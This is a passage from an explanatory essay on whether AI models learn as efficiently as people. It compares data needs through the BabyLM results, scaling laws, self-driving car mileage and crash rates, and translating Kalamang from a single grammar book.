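Sixteen waking hours a day for 18 years is about 105,000 hours. At 2,000 words an hour, that makes 210 million words, or about 280 million tokens, so Patel seems to have counted words as tokens. His ratio of a million to one also holds only near the top of his range. Ten trillion tokens is 50,000 times his figure for a person, 100 trillion is 500,000 times, and 200 trillion is a million times.

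Other estimates of what people hear are lower. The organisers of BabyLM, a research competition, put the figure at about 100 million words by the age of 13. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) cites studies suggesting that children process grammar much as adults do by the age of five, after hearing about 50 million words. For models, the LessWrong essay that Byrnes was answering in the discussion of Atari practice gives training text of 15 trillion tokens for Meta's Llama 3.1 and 40 trillion for its Llama 4 Scout.

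The table shows how many tokens a model trains on for each token a person takes in:

| Person | Model trained on 15 trillion | 40 trillion | 100 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age 5, 50 million words | 225,000 | 600,000 | 1,500,000 |
| Age 13, 100 million words | 113,000 | 300,000 | 750,000 |
| Age 18, 210 million words | 54,000 | 143,000 | 357,000 |

The ratio is enormous under all of these assumptions, though the choice among them can change it nearly thirtyfold. But the child and the model learn different things. A model trained on 15 trillion tokens can answer questions about tax law and translate between dozens of languages, which no five-year-old can do. A fairer comparison would measure how much text each needs to learn the same skill.

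### Training on a child's share of words

BabyLM does this mainly for grammar. It began in 2023, and its two main tracks, Strict and Strict-Small, limit training text to 100 million and 10 million words respectively. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) lists the contents of the standard 100-million-word collection. The largest parts are 28.4 million words of conversation with children, 25.5 million from children's stories, 21.8 million from film subtitles and 15.3 million from Simple English Wikipedia. Entrants may use other text if they keep to the limit.

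Since 2025, entrants have also had to limit repetition, in most cases to ten passes through the text. The organisers had noticed that entries with more computing power did better, and they thought it implausible that children hear everything hundreds of times. (Some children come close. Gwern (2026), in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, mentions that they will watch the same YouTube video hundreds of times.)

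The main grammar test, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one respect, such as "The dogs near the gate bark" and "The dogs near the gate barks". A model gets a pair right if it assigns the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so guessing would score 50 per cent. GPT-BERT, the 2024 winner, was the best model that Bazin and colleagues reviewed. It is trained both to predict the next token and to fill in hidden ones, and it scored 81 per cent after training on 10 million words and 86 per cent after 100 million. Individual people score roughly 90 per cent, and their pooled answers score 96.

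Models do much worse on constructions that children rarely hear. To turn "The boy who is tall is happy" into a question, an English speaker moves the second "is" to the front. A learner using the simpler rule of moving the first "is" would say "Is the boy who tall is happy?" Models trained on about 10 million words of conversation with children did not reliably follow the rule English speakers use. On another test of rarely heard constructions, a model with the older GPT-2 design scored 65 per cent after training on 10 million words. It was hardly better than chance at forming questions, and training on 50 million words did not help.

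*Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) lists no new entry in the Strict track that beat the organisers' GPT-BERT models. The winning entry for language tasks scored 58.4, while the best GPT-BERT model scored 63.0. In the Strict-Small track, the winner led by 58.3 to 57.3. Many teams tried presenting easy text before hard text, but changing the network or the training objective worked better.

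The 2026 leaderboard averages nine measures, covering grammar, everyday knowledge, keeping track of objects and resemblance to human readers. On 8 September the highest Strict-Small score was 42.25, from *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which credits the research to an autonomous AI system called Qiushi Engine. The organisers' GPT-2 model scored 37.38, according to *Looped GPT-BERT* (2026). These averages don't show what percentage of English a model understands, and some of the component scores are very low. On questions about everyday physical actions, the leading entries scored between 36 and 41, while guessing would score 37.5. In the Strict track, the highest score at the time on a test of elementary world knowledge was 59.5, by a model from *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026), while guessing would score 50.

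A model can therefore learn much of ordinary English grammar from about as many words as a child hears. Wilcox (2025) drew a similar conclusion from the first round, but added that the models did not learn in a cognitively plausible way. For grammar alone, a ratio of 100,000 greatly overstates how much more text a model needs than a child. The low scores on world knowledge suggest that models need the extra text mostly for things other than grammar. According to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), models overall need 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data as a child, and still do worse on many tests.

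Even the grammar comparison slightly favours the models. They are usually trained on the same text several times, and only about 10 per cent of GPT-BERT's winning training mixture was speech to children. The 2026 rules also allow entrants to be trained on text generated by a larger model. That text counts towards the word limit, but the trillions of tokens that may have been used to train the larger model do not.

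### Evolution as pretraining

One objection to all these ratios is that they count only from birth. A network starts with random weights, while hundreds of millions of years of evolution have shaped a newborn's brain, so evolution may have done the equivalent of pretraining. Linguists have long debated a version of this. Noam Chomsky argued that what children hear is consistent with too many possible grammars, so they must be born with constraints on possible languages. Bazin and colleagues conclude that language models have not refuted him, because models without such constraints still do badly on the disputed constructions when trained on only as much language as a child gets. These failures don't prove him right either, since a better model without the constraints might succeed.

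Patel replies that the genome is too small to hold a pretrained mind. He puts it at 3 gigabytes, of which 1 to 2 per cent codes for proteins, whereas the weights of a frontier model take up terabytes. The genome's information content is even smaller, at most about 750 megabytes, because each of its roughly 3 billion letters is one of four and so takes two bits. A model with 5 trillion weights, Patel's guess for current systems, would need 10 terabytes at two bytes per weight, more than 13,000 times as much.

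So evolution can't have stored anything like an adult's knowledge in the genome, but a short prior can still save a learner a great deal of experience. EMPA, the program that learnt simple video games in minutes, learnt quickly largely because of a few built-in assumptions about objects, goals and contact. The genome has room for about 6 billion bits, which is plenty for such assumptions. Patel himself thinks evolution probably found good settings and objectives for learning. The LessWrong essay gives curiosity as an example, citing Atari agents with a built-in reward for novelty that eventually beat the human standard on all 57 games in a larger set.

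The size of the genome doesn't show how much of human sample efficiency comes from priors. Patel's better reply is that evolution can't explain why a pretrained model still seems to need so much data for each new skill.

### What the eyes take in

Children also see, hear and touch things while they learn to talk. In 2024 Yann LeCun estimated how much data reaches a child's brain through the eyes in four years. He assumed 2 million optic nerve fibres, each carrying 10 bytes a second, for 16,000 waking hours:

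$$2 \times 10^6 \times 10 \times 16{,}000 \times 3{,}600 \approx 1.15 \times 10^{15} \text{ bytes}$$

A model's training text came to 10 trillion tokens at 2 bytes each, or $2 \times 10^{13}$ bytes. The child therefore had about 57 times as much data as the model. On the same assumptions, a 12-year-old would have about 170 times as much.

The LessWrong essay corrects several of these figures. Measurements on guinea pigs suggest about 10 bits a second per fibre instead of 10 bytes. The two eyes see nearly the same scene, so the second adds perhaps 20 per cent. Recent training sets have up to 40 trillion tokens, but each token carries only about 4 bits of information, although it takes 16 to store. With about 200 million waking seconds by the age of 12, the ratio becomes

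$$\frac{10^6 \times 10 \times 1.2 \times 2 \times 10^8}{4 \times 10^{13} \times 4} = \frac{2.4 \times 10^{15}}{1.6 \times 10^{14}} = 15$$

The training set is four times as large, but each token carries a quarter as much data, so the total for the text is unchanged. The whole fall comes from the change in the estimate for the eyes.

Even the corrected ratio would mean that children get more data than language models. But the signal from the eye is very repetitive, and Gwern calls its raw size meaningless. Someone who sits in a room looking at a screen receives almost the same picture from moment to moment. Gwern notes that attempts to measure the content of images, sound and video usually give the equivalent of a few hundred or a few thousand tokens. At one picture a second and 300 tokens a picture, a 12-year-old would have seen the equivalent of 60 billion tokens. That is in line with Patel's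 estimate of tens to hundreds of billions for all the senses up to adulthood, which is still far less than a frontier model's training text. At 4 bits per token, the corrected optic nerve figure equals 600 trillion tokens, 10,000 times the 60 billion from counting pictures. These two reasonable ways of counting differ too much for the amount of data to settle the argument.

People who lack a sense provide better evidence. Byrnes thinks that more than 99 per cent of the sensory data reaching the brain is visual, though he says he did not check the figure. Yet he points out that people blind from birth are about as intelligent and competent as anyone else, except at tasks that depend on sight, and he thinks the same is true of deafblind people. Patel adds that deaf people who communicate by signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million tokens of language. Gwern is more guarded and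 writes that deaf and blind people do much worse on language tasks but often have normal fluid intelligence.

If people learnt efficiently because of the quantity of sensory data they receive, losing nearly all of it should harm their learning far more than it does. The senses could still help by linking words to objects. A blind child can handle a cup while someone names it, and a few thousand such experiences may help more than years of looking at scenery. So far, giving models pictures has not shown a similar benefit. No BabyLM entry trained on both images and text has beaten the organisers' baselines in that track, though Charpentier and colleagues suspect that the ready-made image data they supplied held the entrants back.

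### Would a model the size of a brain need less text?

Larger networks learn more from each token, and the human brain is very large. Patel puts the number of synapses, the connections between neurons, at 100 trillion, compared with about 5 trillion weights in a frontier model. The LessWrong essay gives 150 trillion synapses and a rumoured 10 trillion weights for one of the largest models. Nobody knows how many weights a synapse is equivalent to, but if it is about one, the brain is 15 to 20 times as large as these models.

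A scaling law gives an estimate of how much this could help. Researchers train many models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fit a formula to the results:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^a} + \frac{B}{D^b}$$

- $L$ is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts new text.
- $E$ is the part of the loss that no model could remove, because text is partly unpredictable.
- $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ the number of training tokens.
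- $A$, $B$, $a$ and $b$ are constants that the researchers estimate.

The cost of training is roughly proportional to $N \times D$. A developer with a fixed budget can therefore make the network 1 per cent larger by using about 1 per cent less text. The larger network lowers the second term by about $a$ per cent, and the smaller amount of text raises the third by about $b$ per cent. Training is compute-optimal, meaning that it gives the lowest loss for the money, when these two effects balance:

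$$a\,\frac{A}{N^a} = b\,\frac{B}{D^b}$$

The network's term is then $b/a$ times the text's term, and the removable loss is $(1 + b/a)\,B/D^b$. Now suppose the network has unlimited weights. Its term disappears, and the text alone can account for all of that loss. The smaller amount of text $D'$ that gives the same loss satisfies

$$\frac{B}{D'^b} = \left(1 + \frac{b}{a}\right)\frac{B}{D^b} \quad\text{so}\quad \frac{D}{D'} = \left(1 + \frac{b}{a}\right)^{1/b}$$

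In their 2022 work on the Chinchilla model, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published exponents of $a = 0.34$ and $b = 0.28$. With these, an infinitely large network would reduce the text needed by a factor of $1.82^{3.57}$, or about 8.5, which Patel rounds to 10. Besiroglu and colleagues corrected the fit in 2024 and got exponents of about 0.35 and 0.37, which give a factor of about 7. With the 2022 exponents, a network 20 times as large would need about 4.5 times less text.

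Many developers deliberately train a small network on more text than is compute-optimal, because a small model is cheaper to run afterwards. More of such a model's remaining loss is due to its size, and it has used a lot of extra text to make up for that. An unlimited network wouldn't need the extra text, so the factor is larger. If $r$ is the network's term divided by the text's term, the general factor is $(1 + r)^{1/b}$:

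| Training text, compared with the compute-optimal amount for that network | Saving with the 2022 exponents | Saving with the corrected exponents |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 8.5 times | 7 times |
| 10 times as much | 29 times | 29 times |
| 100 times as much | 140 times | 180 times |

If the gap is 100,000-fold, an 8.5-fold saving reduces it to about 12,000-fold, and a 140-fold saving reduces it to about 700-fold. Patel concludes that people must be on a different scaling curve from current models.

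That is a good answer to anyone who expects to close the gap just by building larger networks and training them the same way, but it is a poor estimate of how a brain-sized network would learn from a child's share of text. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the formula to networks of up to about 16 billion weights and to 5 billion tokens or more, so infinite weights and 200 million tokens are both far outside the data. The formula also assumes that the effects of network size and amount of text add together. Nobody has established that this holds so far from the tested range, where a huge network might memorise the text or learn in some other way.

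Prediction loss is also an odd measure for comparing people with models. Gwern points out that even GPT-2, a small model from 2019, seems to predict the next token better than people do. People understand and use language well without reaching the loss in the formula, so the amount of text a model needs to reach that loss is not the amount it would need to match a person's language ability.

Gwern thinks size matters but developers train large networks in the wrong way. Gwern proposes building networks with far more weights than the data seem to require and training them on a small, varied set of text at very high learning rates, so that each step makes large adjustments. Such a network would perform badly for most of its training and memorise little, but eventually it might jump, or "catapult", to a solution that generalises much as people do. Gwern calls this speculative and suggests testing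 it by training models with several trillion weights for relatively few steps. The essay also lists facts that are hard to reconcile with any explanation based on brain size. Brain volume varies a lot between people but has only a small effect on intelligence, and some children recover remarkably well after surgeons remove half the brain.

### Getting more out of scarce text

Developers have had little reason to use text sparingly while the internet supplied plenty of it. The simplest way to manage with less is to train on the same text more than once. According to the LessWrong essay, four passes through the same text can work almost as well as one pass through four times as much.

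In *Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining* (2025), researchers found pairs of related documents in a training set, taught a model to write the second from the first, and added its output to the training text. The LessWrong essay reports that this recovered up to about 60 per cent of the improvement from having 20 times as much original text. The models still trained on up to a trillion tokens, so the experiment is weak evidence about learning from as few words as a child encounters. The method also uses extra computing power to find the pairs and write the new documents.

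*Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (2026) first trained a network to predict how grids of cells would change, and then trained it on text. The cells followed a hidden rule, which was different for each sequence. About 160 million tokens of this made later training on ordinary text 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast. Starting with 1.6 billion tokens of web text instead helped less. The network presumably learnt to work out a rule from its context, which is useful for language too. This is good evidence that a network can acquire a prior by training, and that a prior can help more than a much larger quantity of data.

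Yang and colleagues tried to make their BabyLM model use context better by hiding more of the nearby words that revealed the answer. Together with other changes, this raised their overall score only from 42.02 to 42.25. In controlled tasks, they also found that a model could recover its performance on familiar items without being able to apply what it had learnt to new ones.

All these gains are useful, but they are nowhere near a factor of 100,000.

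### Total text, new skills and examples in the prompt

People who argue about sample efficiency often confuse the total text a model needs, the extra data it needs to learn one more skill, and the number of examples it needs in a prompt. Comparing models with people gives very different results for each.

The ratios at the start of this section concern total text. Patel's separate claim about new skills is more damaging if it is right, because a pretrained model does not learn them from scratch. He points to job advertisements in which companies that sell training data recruit specialists to convert old documents into polished Word files or to write realistic legal paperwork. He says each skill takes at least hundreds of experts, who write examples and marking schemes, whereas an educated person does not need a hundred professors to learn another programming language. In reinforcement learning,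 the model may then attempt each task hundreds or thousands of times, while a student might try a textbook problem once or twice.

These figures measure what AI companies buy, which may be more than the minimum a model needs to learn a skill. A company selling to millions of customers wants very reliable work, and will pay for more examples as long as they bring in more than they cost.

Models look much better when the examples are in the prompt. According to the LessWrong essay, a frontier model can often learn an unfamiliar notation from a single example, and can use new programming tools correctly after reading the instructions once. Gwern thinks that neural networks are roughly as good as people at learning from small amounts of data when the comparison is fair, and cites in-context learning as part of the evidence.

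But models appear to need a great deal of text before they can learn from a prompt. Charpentier and colleagues wanted to test BabyLM models by prompting them, but found that in-context learning did not emerge robustly from so little data. They cite earlier research in which induction heads, the pattern-copying circuits behind in-context learning, formed only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. That is about 20 to 40 times what a 13-year-old has heard, yet most 13-year-olds can follow a worked example. Models may therefore match people at learning from a prompt only because they were trained on so much more language than a person hears.

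### Is generality in the algorithm or in the data?

People draw opposite conclusions from these facts partly because they disagree about what makes a learner general. Some think generality comes from the learning algorithm, and that a good enough algorithm would become competent at almost anything from modest experience. Others think an ordinary algorithm becomes general when it is trained on broad enough data.

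Byrnes holds the first view, believing that the brain uses a much better learning method that AI researchers have yet to find. He guesses that this method could train a human-level system on something like one gaming graphics card. The LessWrong essay instead argues that most of the gap disappears after accounting for priors, senses and brain size, and that familiar methods such as learnt world models and replay can close most of the rest, though they usually need more computing power.

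Patel thinks recent progress has come mainly from more and better data, with little clear improvement in learning itself. His evidence is that openly available models trail the best commercial ones by only about four months. Rivals can collect a commercial model's answers through its public interface and train on them, but they cannot copy unpublished training methods that way, so he infers that data matter more. The inference is plausible but not very strong, because rivals also read the same research, hire one another's staff and find similar methods independently.

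Human abilities depend on broad data too. The engineers who sent people to the moon relied on mathematics developed over centuries and on colleagues who had already built rockets, rather than working out rocketry from everyday experience. A person with the same brain but without this inherited knowledge could do far less. This suggests that some of what we call general intelligence belongs to a culture as much as to an individual.

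Broad data cannot fully explain why people learn flexibly. Children become flexible learners, but current models trained on as many words as a child encounters cannot learn reliably from a prompt. It is not yet known whether the child's advantage comes from the learning algorithm or from priors supplied by evolution and the senses. Breadth of data explains much more of what language models can do. If a model was trained on millions of legal documents, its good answers about law show only that it performs well on familiar tasks.

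An inefficient learner can still be useful. Patel observes that a person who had to read every public program on GitHub, the code-sharing site, before becoming a competent developer would not be worth training. A model that needs that much reading can be worth training, because its developer pays for the training once and spreads the cost over billions of uses. Such a model could outperform people at most paid work, and so meet OpenAI's definition of AGI, while being a poor learner by Chollet's definition.

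## Driving: twenty hours of lessons against millions of miles

People who argue that machines learn slowly often use driving as their example. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel writes that a teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice. He estimates that Waymo and Tesla have needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times more data, even counting the teenager's roughly 16 years of earlier experience of the physical world. Waymo runs driverless taxis, while Tesla's software drives customers' cars under the customers' supervision.

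### A new driver and an average driver

Twenty hours may be enough to pass a test, but newly licensed drivers are not yet good drivers. According to the University of Alabama at Birmingham, American drivers aged 16 to 19 are three times as likely per mile to be in a fatal crash as drivers aged 20 and over. Sixteen-year-olds crash 1.5 times as often per mile as 18- and 19-year-olds. The risk falls after the first few months of driving, and many states restrict when and how new drivers may drive for the first year or so. Youth probably explains part of the difference, since the newest drivers are also the youngest.

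Researchers compare self-driving cars with people who have had far more practice than a teenager with 20 hours of lessons. Waymo equates 270 million miles with just over 300 human lifetimes of driving, which makes a lifetime about 900,000 miles, or 30,000 hours at 30 miles an hour. Someone halfway through has driven for 15,000 hours, 750 times as long as the teenager. It is therefore misleading to compare a machine's crash record with the average adult's but its training with a beginner's 20 hours.

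### How far the machines have driven

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, and they add about 50 million every quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). The LessWrong essay that Byrnes was answering (see the discussion of Atari practice) puts Tesla's total at 10 billion supervised miles. It adds that Waymo also trains on billions of simulated miles, using a model that generates realistic camera and laser readings. Tesla trains in its own simulator, which was learnt from its customers' video.

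The table converts these distances to hours at 30 miles an hour. Its figure for a teenager's waking time, about 93,000 hours, is based on an assumed 16 hours a day for 16 years.

| Machine experience | Hours | Compared with 20 hours of practice | Compared with 16 waking years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, 271.3 million driverless miles | 9 million | 450,000 times | 97 times |
| Waymo, each billion simulated miles | 33 million | 1.7 million times | 360 times |
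| Tesla, 10 billion supervised miles | 333 million | 17 million times | 3,600 times |

Patel's ratio fits Tesla. For Waymo it holds only if one counts at least 2.8 billion miles, and so includes simulated driving.

These distances don't measure how much data a machine needs to learn to drive. Waymo's cars could already drive without anyone at the wheel before they covered any of their driverless miles. They covered 74,000 such miles in Phoenix in 2020, the year the public service opened there, and 20.9 million in 2024. Waymo can also train on these miles, but most of the total reflects the growth of its taxi business. Tesla doesn't have to train on every mile its customers drive.

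Machines can learn parts of driving quickly. In 2018 the trade publication Smart Cities Dive reported that a car built by Wayve, a British start-up, had learnt in 20 minutes to stay in its lane. The car used one camera and reinforcement learning, which rewarded it for travelling without human help. But staying in a lane is much easier than dealing with traffic, and nobody has put a driverless car on public roads after only about 20 hours of training.

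### Levels of automation

NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) reports that Yann LeCun used the example in November 2026, contrasting the 17-year-old with the absence of "level-5" driving. SAE International, an engineering standards body, defines the levels. The explanations below come from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), and the placing of Tesla comes from *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026).

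| Level | What the automation does | Systems |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Does part of the driving while a person watches the road, ready to take over at any moment | Tesla's supervised software, Ford's BlueCruise, General Motors' Super Cruise |
| 3 | Drives alone in certain conditions, with a person in the driver's seat who takes over on request | Very few |
| 4 | Does all the driving in certain conditions, without supervision | Waymo, Zoox |
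| 5 | Does all the driving in all conditions | None |

The levels describe where a car can drive without help, not how well it drives. A level 4 car can be safer than people on the streets it serves, and a level 5 car could in principle drive badly everywhere. A new driver is like that level 5 car, able to attempt almost any road but more likely than an experienced driver to crash on it.

### Crash rates

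El Español reports, using Waymo's figures, that the company's cars have 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, while human drivers in the same areas have 3.77. That is 82 per cent fewer, or 841 fewer crashes over the whole distance driven. Waymo claims 95 per cent fewer crashes that cause serious injury or death.

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed study by Kusano and colleagues, covers an earlier 56.7 million miles. They found 85 per cent fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries and 96 per cent fewer at intersections, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. Kusano's team works for Waymo, so an outside check is useful.

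*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an IIHS preprint, compares crashes of level 4 self-driving cars with those of human drivers from 2021 to 2024. The comparison was difficult mainly because, for most of this period, companies had to report almost any contact, whereas American drivers leave over half of all crashes unreported. The researchers read descriptions of 736 crashes involving driverless or supervised level 4 cars from several companies, and judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22 per cent of them to the police. They counted a crash if an airbag had gone off, for example, but generally not if someone complained of pain and then left the scene.

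By this standard, Waymo's driverless cars had 64 crashes in about 50 million miles. Smart Cities Dive gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, so Waymo's was 68 per cent lower. Waymo's rate was 76 per cent lower in Phoenix and 35 per cent lower in San Francisco, but 4 per cent higher in Austin, where it had driven little. The judgements were subjective, but Waymo would have needed about 203 qualifying crashes, over three times as many, to match the human rate.

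Waymo's cars are also newer than most, which might explain some of the advantage. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises an insurance study of 25.3 million miles that accounted for this. Waymo had 92 per cent fewer bodily-injury claims than drivers in general and 90 per cent fewer than people driving recent cars with modern safety aids. Time of day is harder to account for. Human crash rates peak between midnight and 4 a.m., according to *do time of day and day of week matter*, a study on Waymo's website, but Teoh and colleagues lacked the mileage data to match the time of day.

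Waymo's cars are therefore very probably safer than the average driver on the city streets they serve. Being safer than average falls short of superhuman performance, because the average includes people who are drunk or half asleep. Waymo's cars also haven't driven far enough to compare deaths alone, since human drivers would have had only three or four fatal crashes over the same distance at the national rate of 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles.

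No comparable figure exists for Tesla. A crash rate for supervised driving would measure the software and the person together, so it would not show how often the person had prevented a crash.

### Freeways and hand signals

All these comparisons cover only surface streets, and Waymo has done worse on freeways. In November 2026 the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways because they had repeatedly driven into active construction zones. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reports that Waymo cars were in 536 of the 572 autonomous vehicle crashes recorded in California that year up to 19 November. That count isn't adjusted for mileage, so it mostly reflects how many of the autonomous vehicles are Waymo's.

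AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026) describes two recalls of 4,488 vehicles. One followed eleven incidents in closed freeway lanes, none of which caused a collision. The other concerned a crash on 8 May at an intersection where police were directing traffic by hand. The car stopped when an officer signalled. Most people would have remembered the signal after losing sight of the officer, but when other vehicles blocked the car's view, it moved forward and hit another car.

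A few incidents can't establish how often such errors happen, and people also drive into roadworks by mistake. But the incidents do suggest that the cars' low crash rate on ordinary streets is a poor guide to how they will handle unusual situations, which matter most for judging generality.

### Byrnes's equal-data test

The usual reply to the 20-hour figure is that teenagers have had years of preparation. Before their first lesson, they can recognise a cyclist, judge how fast something is approaching and guess that a child may run after a ball. The LessWrong essay compares these years to pretraining and the lessons to fine-tuning, a shorter round of training for a particular task.

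Byrnes accepts that comparing 30 hours of lessons with all of Waymo's data is unfair. To make the data equal, he imagines a general learning algorithm that spends the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, playing Minecraft, watching videos and reading, and then gets 30 hours in real cars with minimal instruction. He says no known algorithm would then drive as well as a human. If one existed, he argues, somebody would already have used it, because that would have been far easier than what Waymo and Tesla have done.

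Teenagers learning to drive have prior knowledge from years of walking, cycling and watching traffic, but they also transfer it to a machine they have never controlled. This shifts the argument from how much the learner knew to how well it can use what it knew. Patel similarly notes that people can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control within hours, while robots trained on millions of hours of demonstrations still can't do complex, open-ended work.

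Nobody has built such a driver, but this is weaker evidence than a failed attempt would be, because the training might cost too much or the finished network might be too big for a car. Byrnes anticipated and rejected both explanations but did not give his reasons in that discussion.

The essay's author replied that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2, the Atari agent, had a 60 per cent chance of learning to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied real driving. But two years of continuous driving is about 17,500 hours, nearly 600 times Byrnes's figure of 30. The author also conceded that a few algorithmic ideas are still missing, particularly for learning models of the world that transfer to new situations. The author therefore accepted much of Byrnes's claim, but considered the missing ideas less exotic than Byrnes does.

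### Fitting a driver into 16 gigabytes

The author's other explanation is that the network is small. Tesla's Hardware 4 car computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for 32 billion weights at four bits each if no other software used any of it. If one synapse counts as one weight, the brain, with 150 trillion synapses, is about 4,700 times as large. Smaller networks generally need more data to reach the same performance, so the car might need so many miles because of its computer and not because its learning method is poor.

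How much this could explain depends on a scaling law for driving, which nobody in the exchange supplied. Under the scaling law for language models, unlimited size reduced the data needed by a factor of up to about 180, and that was for a small network trained on 100 times the economical amount of data. If driving behaved like text, a reduction that large would account for the 97-fold difference between Waymo's driverless miles and a teenager's waking life, but not Tesla's 3,600-fold difference. It would account for very little of the difference when the comparison is with 20 hours of lessons.

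A car's memory also limits only the size of the network in the car. A company could train a much larger network in a data centre on a few hours of driving, then use it to generate as many training examples as the smaller network needs. This might fail if the smaller network couldn't learn the skill, but then more miles wouldn't help either.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

To find out whether the networks are too small or the training method is inadequate, researchers could train networks of several sizes, from one small enough to run in a car to the largest their budget allows. Each would get the same broad preparation, including as much traffic as a child sees as a passenger. Each would then practise in a real car with an instructor, though the larger ones could run on computers outside the car. One commenter on the essay noted why the instruction matters: people get feedback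 on their own mistakes, whereas pretraining consists mostly of other people's behaviour.

The researchers would measure how many hours each network needed to drive as safely as a new driver with 30 hours of practice, on unfamiliar roads with some roadworks and police signals. If the hours fell steadily towards 30 as the networks grew, size would be a good explanation for the gap. If they levelled off at thousands, Byrnes would probably be right that the method is at fault. If even the car-sized network needed only about 30 hours, what had been missing was broad preparation. A single failure at the largest size would not settle much, because that network would still be much smaller than a brain.

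### The verdict under each view

On the performance view, Waymo's cars are evidence of machine intelligence because they do a paid job, apparently with fewer crashes than the people they replace. On this view, it doesn't matter how many miles they needed to learn to drive. The "Levels of AGI" grid would still rank them as narrow, because they only drive.

Judged by learning ability, the same cars do badly. They have had vastly more driving practice than any person, yet after the crash in May, Waymo didn't begin sending out a software update for hand signals until mid-September. Some of the delay may have been caution or paperwork, and an update reaches the whole fleet, while every teenager has to learn separately. A car can thus drive better than the average adult and still learn much more slowly than a 17-year-old, so citing only the crash rate or only the 20 hours of lessons leaves out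 half of the evidence.

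## Reading against experience: a grammar book, colour and game manuals

Someone can learn from a driving handbook what every sign means and still be unable to steer. Language models have learnt most of what they can do from text, although developers now also train them by trial and reward on tasks such as programming. So how far their skills are evidence of general intelligence depends partly on what a learner can get from reading alone.

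### Learning Kalamang from one book

A well-known test of learning from a book uses Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea. It has fewer than 200 speakers and virtually no presence on the web, according to a Google report quoted in Slator's *Google AI Chief Touts Ultra Low Resource Machine Translation*. A model therefore cannot have learnt much, if any, Kalamang during pretraining.

In *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book* (2023), Tanzer, Suzgun and colleagues had language models translate test sentences using material from a 500-page grammar of Kalamang, a word list and some example sentences with translations. *Cartridges* (2025), which reuses the test, gives the number of example pairs as 375. The models of the time could not take in the whole book at once, so each prompt contained only selected passages. A person who did not know Kalamang studied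 the same material and translated the same test sentences.

The researchers scored the translations with a measure called chrF:

$$\text{chrF} = \frac{5PR}{4P + R}$$

Here $P$ is the percentage of the translation's short character sequences that also occur in a reference translation, and $R$ is the percentage of the reference's sequences that occur in the translation. A perfect match scores 100. The measure is crude. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation* (Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues, 2026), the reference was "Rustam wanted to bathe but he felt cold", and a model wrote "Rustam wants to wash and he feels cold". The model's translation had almost the right meaning but lost points on half of its words.

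The best model of 2023 scored 44.7 when translating from Kalamang into English and 45.8 when translating from English into Kalamang. The person scored 51.6 and 57.0. A year later, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could hold the entire book in its prompt, scored 59.1 when translating into Kalamang.

Researchers disagree about whether Gemini's score matched the person's. *Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book* (Shaw, Mee and colleagues, 2025) calls Gemini's score better than human, while *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction* (Petty, Goe and Linzen, 2026) says the models fell short of the human baseline. The two-point difference is too small to settle the question. When Shaw and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 the same test, it scored 58.2 with a standard deviation of 3.0.

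The human baseline is also not very reliable. Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, point out that there were only 50 test sentences in each direction, all short and easy, and that the person who set the baseline may have learnt from them during the test. In Google's follow-up, that person also rated the models' translations alongside their own.

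The models still learnt a lot from their prompts. Without any material, GPT-4.1 scored only 17.4. Reading a book's worth of text and then translating about as well as someone who studied the same book shows good sample efficiency, although the model had prior knowledge from training on text in many other languages.

### Examples or explanations?

A grammar book contains explanations, such as where the verb goes, and example sentences with translations. Aycock and colleagues tested a smaller Gemini model with each separately. They scored the results with chrF++, a version of the measure that also takes word order into account.

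| Material in the prompt | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations only | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Examples and word pairs only | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |

The examples and word pairs make up less than a fifth of the text but account for nearly all of the benefit. Adding the explanations made no real difference to translation into English. It improved translation into Kalamang by 3.6 points, but by only 0.7 when the researchers laid out the examples more clearly. Aycock and colleagues found that they could predict a prompt's score from how many of the test sentences' words it contained, which suggests that the explanations helped mainly by mentioning more Kalamang words. Shaw and colleagues found the same pattern with GPT-4.1, which scored 56.7 with example sentences alone and 58.2 with the grammar as well. *Reasoning over Grammar*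 (2026) cites further research in which grammatical information did not help and asking the model to reason about it step by step made the translations worse.

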